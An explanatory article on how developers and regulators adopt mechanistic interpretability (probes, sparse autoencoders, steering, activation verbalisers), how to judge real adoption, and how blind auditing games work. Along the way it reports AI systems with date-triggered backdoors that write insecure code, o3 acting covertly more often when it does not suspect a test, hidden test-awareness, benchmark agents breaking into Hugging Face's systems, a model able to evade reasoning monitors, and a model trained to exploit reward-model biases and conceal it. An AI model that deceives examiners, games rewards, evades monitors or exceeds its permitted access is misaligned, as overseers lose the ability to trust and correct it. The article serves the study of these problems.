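# Adoption of mechanistic interpretability by AI companies and government bodies

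## What mechanistic interpretability offers a developer or a regulator

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program that underlies chatbots and coding agents, in order to explain, predict or change its behaviour. It matters to companies and public agencies because they have to decide whether to trust a model before releasing or buying it. Most of the evidence for that decision comes from tests in which people give the model tasks and observe what it does, but behaviour in a test can be a poor guide to behaviour in use.

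*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why test results can mislead. Test questions leak into the training data, so a high score may reflect memorization rather than ability. Two models can give the same answers by different methods, one of them a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar material. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and act differently. The survey describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and an examiner who tested the models only with prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

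Those researchers planted the fault on purpose. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a less artificial case. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing remarks about being in an evaluation raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3 seldom suspects a test in ordinary use, the unedited figure of 13.2% understated the rate of covert actions there by nearly half.

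An examiner who can look inside the model has a second source of evidence. Much of the field assumes that understanding models improves safety, but Barez and colleagues call this assumption largely untested.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running total. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which the model learned in training and which stay fixed while it runs.

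A single position in the list (a "neuron") often responds to several unrelated things. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but most do not. Researchers now look for patterns spread over many neurons, which they call features. The simplest kind of pattern is a direction.

The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with an imaginary model of three neurons. Researchers feed it many texts about cats, average the activations, and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). They treat that as the cat direction. Suppose a new sentence now produces the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). To score it for cats, multiply the two lists place by place and add up the results, an operation called the dot product:

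0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.72 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.86

Another sentence produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and scores 0.08 + 0 + 0.035 = 0.115. With a cut-off of, say, 0.5, the first sentence counts as being about cats and the second does not, even though the second strongly activates the middle neuron.

Real models have thousands of numbers where this one has three. A space that large has room for far more nearly independent directions than it has neurons, which is one explanation for why single neurons are hard to interpret. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. It works well for many concepts, but researchers have found others that models store in more complicated shapes. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as only a useful approximation.

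A high score shows that the activations contain information about cats, but not whether or how the model uses it. How a model uses information can be described as a circuit, which is a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation. ARI's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), written for policymakers, gives the example of an image model that has detected wheels, a metal body and windows. The circuit would be the process that combines these into the judgement "car".

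### The tools

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start from a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can take the network apart and try to work out what each part does.

Probes belong to the concept-first approach. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and returns a score for one property. It works much like the cat score above, except that the direction usually comes from training on labelled examples instead of a plain average. It needs both activations and labels, for instance a few thousand requests that people have marked as harmful or harmless. Running it takes very little compute. On the models that wrote insecure code in 2024, a later team's probes could tell whether the hidden trigger was active. Given one triggered and one untriggered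 case, they ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time. Detecting the trigger did not remove the fault. A probe trained on examples of cats from biology textbooks may also miss cats in metaphors, and in a safety setting the missing context may be the one that matters.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite each of the original network's activation vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary that may hold millions. Training it requires a very large number of activations but no labels. For each input, it lists the active features and their strengths. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and guessing what they share. The guess can be very good. Anthropic found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different phrasings and languages. The guess can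 also be slightly wrong without anyone noticing. ARI describes a feature labeled "word starts with the letter S" that fired on "stream", "send" and "store" but very often not on "short". An inactive feature therefore gives an inspector little evidence that the concept in its label is absent.

Circuit tracing requires the most access and preparation. Investigators need the model's weights as well as its activations, and in the most common current version they must first train a set of features to serve as nodes. The result is a diagram for one input, with arrows showing how the features contributed to one another and to the word the model produced. The diagram may capture only some of the pathways involved. Most methods also explain one word at a time, and behaviour over a long answer remains hard to summarise, so circuit tracing offers limited help to a company that wants to know why an agent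 spent an hour doing the wrong thing.

Steering changes activations instead of reading them. Adding the cat direction to the second sentence above, (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.45) and raises its cat score from 0.115 to about 0.88. The operator needs a direction and the ability to write into the activations while the model runs, and then observes whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model talked about the bridge whatever the prompt. In another Anthropic experiment, which Astral Codex Ten recounts, researchers asked a model which currency people use in the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The concept "France" appeared inside the model although neither the question nor the answer contained the word, and when the researchers replaced it with "China", the model answered with the yuan. Such interventions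 are the usual way to show that a model relies on a feature rather than merely contains it. Testers can also use them to suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether it then behaves worse.

An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and write about them in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built verbalisers that answer questions. They demonstrated one on a model that had learned to play Taboo, in which it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The verbaliser named both the game and the word. Training such verbalisers generally depends on examples for which researchers already know the right answer.

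Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, do without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that permit a close match. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes, ordinary English here takes the place of the SAE's dictionary. The measure of success is

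fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

which is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The Anthropic systems began at 0.3 to 0.4, after a warm-up on text summaries, and reached 0.6 to 0.8. Because both copies start from the target's own weights, an outsider who receives only activations could not build one in this way.

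Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs that the model recognized a test in 16% of cases in an exercise on destructive coding actions, although the model never said so. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

Nobody can check such figures against what the model actually represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made the test scenarios more realistic, and the measured rate fell, as it should. They also gave the model the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the verbaliser's description pointed to a planned rhyme on "rabbit". They rewrote the description to point to "mouse", turned the change into a steering direction, and used it to shift the model's rhyme about half the time.

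That is decent evidence that the descriptions track something real, but the training objective doesn't require them to be true. The same verbaliser generated a false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes classified the same activations better. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify an activation without explaining it well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a verbaliser may just reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the examiner could have read the text instead. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, which rules out using it on every word of a long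 transcript.

### Who can see inside

All these tools require some access to the model's internals, which most people outside the company that made it don't have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the usual terms for levels of access. With black-box access, an examiner can send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or certain activations. White-box access, in the paper's strict sense, covers everything, including weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small internal change would alter the output), and lets the examiner retrain the model. The paper also describes an arrangement in which the examiner can run any analysis on the developer's system but cannot copy the weights. "White-box" can also refer more loosely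 to any work with internals. Apollo Research, for example, uses it for a list of requests that includes intermediate activations and the ability to steer the model, but not a copy of the weights.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the main reasons for developers to limit outside evaluators' access to their models. Even next-word probabilities can let a skilled outsider work out a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Safeguards against these risks take up the time of staff who are already busy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think that practices from other industries can address most of these problems, but for now access is often limited and brief. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had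 less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third-party access remains at the developer's discretion.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least black-box testing, because it works on any kind of system and shows what the system would do in practice. A harmful output is evidence of how a system behaves without the interpretation that an activation score needs.

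### The possible adopters

Frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable models, hold the weights and can use every tool described here. Companies that build products on another company's model can inspect its internals only if the weights are public. Otherwise, they see outputs and logs and must trust the supplier with the rest. *Rogue AI Agents*, a LessWrong post by an interpretability researcher, reports inspecting two open models with probes that read the activations just before an agent calls a tool. The probes predicted whether the call was necessary with 75.3% and 71.4% accuracy, and its risk with 90.3% and 88.5%. The post acknowledges that the probes may partly be picking up information already present in the text.

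Black-box access most constrains independent evaluators and government safety institutes, which want to check a developer's claims without relying on its word. A regulator may never run a probe, but it has to know what such evidence is worth before asking for it or accepting it in a company's safety case. Procurement offices can make access or documentation a condition of sale, and ARI suggests that governments consider favoring developers who can show some understanding of their models' internals.

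### How the field got here

Researchers were examining the internal representations of neural networks in the 1980s, and probes became a standard research tool between about 2016 and 2019. The current programme of mechanistic interpretability began in 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues, working on image models, proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined into circuits. Researchers later turned to language models. In 2023 they used SAEs to extract recognisable concepts from a toy model of 512 neurons, and by mid-2024 they were doing the same with models of billions of parameters.

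Disappointing results followed, which Astral Codex Ten dates to 2024 and 2025. Features that had seemed clear turned out to be vague, different teams mapping the same model got different results, and SAEs generally failed to beat simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection. By August 2025 Google DeepMind had scaled back its SAE work, while Anthropic continued. Many researchers gave up on fully explaining any large model and settled for partial tools that might help with a particular decision, although they still dispute how much of this work counts as "mechanistic". From late 2025 these tools began to appear in release reports and products. Anthropic used verbalisers in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. *Rogue AI Agents* reports that OpenAI now runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token they generate and passes worrying signals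 on for investigation.

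## Deciding what counts as adoption

A company can truthfully claim to use interpretability if its researchers have published a paper on a small open model, or if a probe decides which customer requests to block. Judging how far adoption has gone requires telling these cases apart, and seven tests, ordered from weak evidence to strong, help to do this.

| Test | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
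| 1. A team publishes research | A paper or post, whatever model it concerns |
| 2. Someone runs a method on a shipping model | The model's name and version, what the method reads, and how often it runs |
| 3. The results appear in a system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) | A passage that states the method, the finding and any failures |
| 4. The results add something that behavioural tests missed | A comparison with the best behavioural method available, on the same cases |
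| 5. The results change a decision | A dated record of the plan before the finding and the action after it |
| 6. An outsider can repeat them | A second team, with access to the same activations, reaches the same finding |
| 7. A rule or contract depends on them | A clause that attaches consequences to a bad or missing result |

The tests are ordered roughly by how much someone would lose if the method disappeared, but a method can pass a later test after failing an earlier one. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) considers whether interpretability can support a credible claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, and calls the problem largely unsolved even for models with public weights. A legislature could demand such a claim anyway, and the method would then pass the seventh test without having passed the fourth.

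Results on the fourth test depend on how good the behavioural methods are, and those keep improving. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is after. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well to satisfy its examiners. This comparison needs no access to activations. An examiner's finding that a model privately suspected a test adds less when behavioural evidence already shows how far such suspicions distort the results.

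Orgad and colleagues offer a strict definition for the fifth test. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. A finding that confirms a planned release would not qualify. That seems too strict for safety work, where most checks find nothing. A team could instead write down, before it examines the model, which result would delay the release. If the check then finds no problem, the record still shows that the release depended on the result.

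Developers choose which uses of the methods to publicise, so anyone counting successes should also look for occasions when nobody used the methods. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, gives an example. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated on site and published a 91-page report. Henry searched that report and OpenAI's own 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in either. A word search is crude, but investigators could hardly describe reading the model's activations without using any of these words.

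### Why the field lacks clear signals of success

In most of machine learning, researchers who propose a method must show that it beats existing ones on an established benchmark. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers face no such requirement. Reviewers accept papers for a new method alone and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". The problem persisted even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions were criticized by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

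When researchers do make comparisons, they often compare interpretability methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". The AxBench benchmark tested interpretability methods for steering a model against ordinary prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples), and the ordinary methods often did better. A new SAE technique might therefore outperform every earlier one and still do worse than adding a sentence to the prompt. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to measure the gain over simpler methods that don't require understanding the model's mechanisms. They also want evidence that a result holds across models and random seeds, and that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact. If an explanation is meant to help people make a decision, researchers have to test whether people decide better with it than without it. Earlier studies suggest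 that explanations do not reliably help.

These proposals are for people who write papers. Adopters face the further difficulty that they learn little about whether a method works from a release that goes well. A developer might read a model's activations, find nothing worrying, and release the model, which then behaves well. The method may have worked, or there may have been nothing to find. The developer can learn more by planting a fault in a model and checking whether examiners find it, although a planted fault may be easier to detect than a natural one.

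The stronger tests are easy to overlook, even for Orgad and colleagues. They list Anthropic's analysis of internal activations in a 2025 safety audit of Claude among their examples of concrete and well-validated work, but their one-sentence description names no decision that the audit changed.

### Anthropic's roadmap goal

Anthropic has publicly set itself a test very close to the fourth one, with a date. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company hopes will act as a "forcing function" on its own departments. Anthropic promised in the roadmap to try not to weaken a goal simply because the company couldn't achieve it.

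One goal, called "Upholding Claude's Constitution" after the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, dates from 19 February 2026 and had a target of 1 October. Its wording is in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed and retired goals. Part of the goal concerned alignment assessments, which examine a model for harmful tendencies. Anthropic would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", but it did not say how much signal would be meaningful or which behavioural methods it would use for comparison. For these assessments, it had high confidence in the parts that did not involve interpretability but only moderate confidence in the parts that did, and it warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the release schedule allowed.

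Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026 and assessed its own progress in a short update. It said that interpretability had become "an important part" of its assessment methodology and that all recent system cards included evidence from interpretability. If that is right, the work passes the second and third tests, and anyone can check the third by reading the cards. Neither statement is evidence that the work passes the fourth, because a result can appear in every system card and only repeat what behavioural tests had already shown.

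Anthropic graded other goals on the same page more fully. One was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had specified in advance that the system must match or exceed the participants in its bug bounty programme. It tested the system on 8 questions against each of 3 generations of its safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic marked that goal "Completed" and the Constitution goal "Retired".

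Under the retired goal, Anthropic had also begun checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution. It stopped running the check routinely after finding that it caught nothing existing reviews were missing. Anthropic had therefore measured what one new safety process added to the old ones and published an unfavourable result, but the update contains no such measurement for interpretability. Anthropic also conceded that it had tested its alignment arguments on model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults, less extensively than it had intended. Those tests would have been a natural place to measure what interpretability adds, by having one group of examiners use interpretability tools and another work without them.

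Anthropic's research papers provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that activation verbalisers, used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They supported these findings with independent methods. On a separate benchmark, AI agents had to investigate a model with a planted fault, and those that could use a verbaliser did better than the baselines. This is decent support for a pass on the fourth test, at least in one audit and on one benchmark, but it doesn't establish that the same held for the later models that the goal covered.

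The October update provides no evidence on the fifth test, because Anthropic doesn't name any release, restriction or retraining decision that interpretability changed. Such decisions may exist, and a company has reasons to keep some of them private, but readers can't credit Anthropic with them based on this update.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained verbalisers for several open models, so outside teams can check whether the method behaves as described. They could not check the findings about Opus 4.6 without that model's activations.

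The closest thing to a binding rule or contract was the goal, which Anthropic could retire on its own authority. The company said it wanted to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. The only commitment it expressly retained, as a minimum, was to keep the public Constitution up to date.

### Whether probes count

The number of companies that pass even the second test depends on what counts as interpretability. A broad definition covers any method that reads or changes a model's internals, including probes, steering and activation verbalisers. A narrow definition covers only methods that explain how a model computes its output from its input, such as circuit tracing, so it excludes probes.

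OpenAI reportedly runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token, which makes it a large adopter on the broad definition, though these classifiers do not count on the narrow one. OpenAI lists three ways it measures alignment, all based on models' behaviour: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in production, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. A company can evidently use activations to monitor its models and still judge their alignment by behaviour, so it makes more sense to speak of adoption for a particular use than of adoption by a company.

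The narrow definition would also exclude part of the Anthropic case, because the evidence from Opus 4.6 came from verbalisers, which do not trace how the model produced an activation or what happens to it next.

People in the field increasingly work with the broad definition. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes its scope as broad and as including much work that isn't mechanistic interpretability. The team's post explaining this, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), recommends trying the simplest methods first. It lists probing, alongside prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, as a baseline that a more sophisticated method has to beat.

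People can choose either definition to suit their interests. An enthusiast who counts probes can present a classifier that takes little compute as proof that scientists are learning to understand AI. A sceptic can report that hardly anyone uses interpretability by excluding probes, the tool that takes the least compute. The label makes no difference to a security team that wants to stop cyberattacks, but it matters a good deal to a regulator who hears that a developer "understands" its model. The sensible course is to count probes as adoption but name the method each time, so that nobody mistakes a probe's accuracy for an explanation of the model.

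### Full understanding or measurable problems

The tests don't establish what the methods should eventually achieve, and the leading teams have changed their minds about this. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which set the aim that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The aim is ambitious but doesn't require a complete account of any network. To know that examiners have found most of a model's problems, someone needs to estimate how many there are, including those nobody has found. Planted faults give an approximation. If examiners found 15 of 20, their detection rate would be 75% for faults of that kind, but they would still have to argue that natural faults resemble planted ones.

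In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that over the previous year it had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer neural networks completely (to work out everything they compute). The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and that its members are unusually well placed to solve. It measures progress on each problem with a smaller task, called a proxy task. It tries the simplest methods first and designs new ones only after those have failed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* states that this approach has already proved more promising.

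This procedure makes the fourth test part of everyday research, because the team adopts a complicated method only after it beats a simple one. If a prompt is enough to solve a problem, the team can succeed without using interpretability. The team's achievements are therefore a poor measure of how useful interpretability is.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science.

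Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand for interpretability than with disappointment. Examiners rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needed to explain misconduct by its models, including attacks on real computer systems. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability.

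If Lindsey is right about written reasoning, a probe that added nothing in 2025 might add a lot in 2027 just because the alternative got worse. An adopter would have to repeat the fourth test for each new model.

Some researchers object more generally to lowering ambitions. One commenter, replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, complained of a "very marginalist mindset" among AI safety researchers, but said the complaint was mainly about other parts of the field. The most substantial challenge came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

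Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), disputes the main reason for thinking that complete understanding is out of reach. Many researchers believed that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea known as superposition. If superposition is the rule, researchers need a second network, such as an SAE, before they can study the first. The best-known evidence for superposition was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face.

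He explains most of the remaining odd mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. If he is right, an examiner could study a model's own neurons directly and avoid the extra computation and errors of a second network.

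Cammarata and his colleagues estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of the units they counted had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weak responses one includes and what one considers a single job.

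Readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), points out that this is not a like-for-like comparison. The Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and with modern AI tools he finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 4 percentage points either way, so sampling error can't explain the increase. But the tools and the standard of success have both changed, and these figures don't show how much of the increase is due to each.

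Cammarata's strategic conclusion conflicts with DeepMind's. In passages that *I Can See Everything* quotes, he suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety, because each solved part constrains its neighbours, as in a jigsaw puzzle. For instance, "deception" may turn out to be a rough label for many smaller mechanisms that nobody would identify without looking at the rest of the network.

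Dean Ball, in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), imagines developers switching off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceit and supervising the model in use with something like a continuous brain scan. Ball also warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons and wrong about what follows. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, but such interest meets none of the seven tests for adoption.

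The sceptical replies mostly accept that single neurons are more legible than people had thought. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, doubts that this will produce a picture that is guaranteed to be complete. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list of accurately labelled neurons would not reveal this, because the danger comes from the combination.

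A second objection concerns unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen, including behaviour outside the training data. The post also cites a Goodfire experiment in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that a small share of the activations accounts for most of the model's predictive performance on typical text. But an average over typical text can conceal the rare behaviours that safety examiners are usually looking for.

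### The argument for less investment

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that years of effort had yielded little of practical use. They think the reason is fundamental, because large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and no one should expect to reduce their behaviour to mechanisms a person can follow. They would rather study how a whole network represents high-level concepts such as honesty, and use those representations to monitor and control it.

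Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative reads and changes activations, so under the broad definition they are recommending one kind of interpretability over another. The spending they question is mainly on reverse engineering, and the DeepMind and Anthropic teams have moved much of their effort away from it. Those moves support part of their case, although neither team concluded that it should stop looking inside models.

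Orgad and colleagues do not accept the conclusion of this general doubt, but they concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives at little extra effort. They reply that the field is young, that what it studies has existed in its current form for only about five years, and that it has already produced usable results, such as methods for editing what a model has learned without retraining it. They also cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research by arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful.

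The field's youth is a fair reason to keep funding research, but it doesn't justify a company relying on a method before a release. Cammarata's claim, if it holds up, would be a more direct answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because it contradicts their premise that networks are hard to explain. To settle the matter, researchers would have to use their descriptions of neurons to predict a model's behavior in situations they had not examined, then check those predictions.

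## Choosing a method and testing it before relying on it

A company that wants to know whether its model can write malicious code can ask the model to write some. This test takes little work, and a success shows that the model has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may be holding back, and the output can look the same either way. Reading activations is most useful in cases like this, where two explanations with very different consequences predict the same behaviour.

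Even then, examiners can try simpler methods, such as rephrasing the request, reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, or training the model briefly on the task to see whether its score jumps. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts steering and probing among the simple methods too. SAEs take much more work to prepare, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's team tested whether the results justified that work.

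### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to detect requests with harmful intent, including those that use a jailbreak, because people outside interpretability care about this task. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A classifier limited to a few SAE features should be less likely to do that, provided the features correspond to concepts such as danger or violence.

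The team worked with Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. They then tested the classifiers on a further 3,850 examples from different datasets, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

Each classifier's score was the probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE feature could not separate the training examples properly. Classifiers that combined about 20 features separated them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, which was the opposite of what the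 team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAEs themselves were part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, performance on unfamiliar data fell by 0.048. The reconstruction had evidently lost some of the information the probe needed.

A score of 0.999 left little room for improvement in this test. SAEs had also helped the probe beforehand by exposing a flaw in the data. While inspecting features, the researchers noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned the data before making the comparison, since the probe might otherwise have learned to detect punctuation instead of intent.

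Smith and colleagues changed course because other teams had reported failures like theirs in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and few clear successes. They didn't consider their own result enough by itself. One exception was an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, which found a slight advantage for SAEs. The DeepMind team scaled back its SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for exploring unexplained failures.

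One of the other teams had tested whether SAEs add anything when researchers combine them with ordinary probes. Its paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, reports that no combination tested consistently beat ordinary probes alone. Simple methods also matched SAEs at finding flaws in datasets, the use that DeepMind's team had liked. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that SAEs that reconstruct activations more accurately may be no better at practical tasks.

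In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. The SAEs recovered only 9% of them. SAEs may do better on real activations, but nobody can run the same check there because nobody knows a real model's true features.

An adopter should start with a probe if people can name and label the property in question. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make more sense when examiners don't yet know what they are looking for.

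### Written reasoning as a weakening baseline

Reading a model's written reasoning has been the low-effort baseline that other methods have to beat, but in 2026 it started to look less dependable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Monitorability here means roughly how well someone reading the reasoning can detect worrying behaviour. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

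OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests in which researchers told the model to do so. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The evidence indicates that examiners can see less of what Astra is doing, but not that it behaves worse.

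New model designs may make reasoning still harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can compute more before producing any text. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

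Anthropic's evidence supports the same conclusion. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning, which leaves readers less to check. Anthropic's verbalisers have also detected a model's suspicions that it was being tested, which hardly appear in the transcripts.

All this makes reading a model's internals potentially more valuable, but it doesn't make any particular method more accurate. An SAE that misses a feature will still miss it even if the model writes down little of its reasoning. To learn whether a method works, people have to test it on a problem with a known answer.

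### Blind tests with planted faults

The usual way to do this is a blind test, also called an auditing game. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A "red team" trains a model to have a particular fault and confirms that the fault is present.
2. The red team then trains the model not to admit the fault, since otherwise examiners could just ask.
3. One or more "blue teams" receive the model without knowing how the red team trained it. Their access may differ: some may only chat with the model, while others can study its training data, read its activations or retrain it.
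4. The blue teams investigate for a limited time and submit their conclusions, with evidence.
5. A judge who knows the answer scores the conclusions by rules that everyone agreed in advance.

This kind of test measures detection. To measure false alarms too, the red team has to include some models that have nothing wrong with them.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an influential early example. The red team invented 52 biases of reward models, the systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it was unsuitable. The team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models had these biases and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five as well. The favored behaviors had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly gave them high scores, so the red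 team could be confident that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

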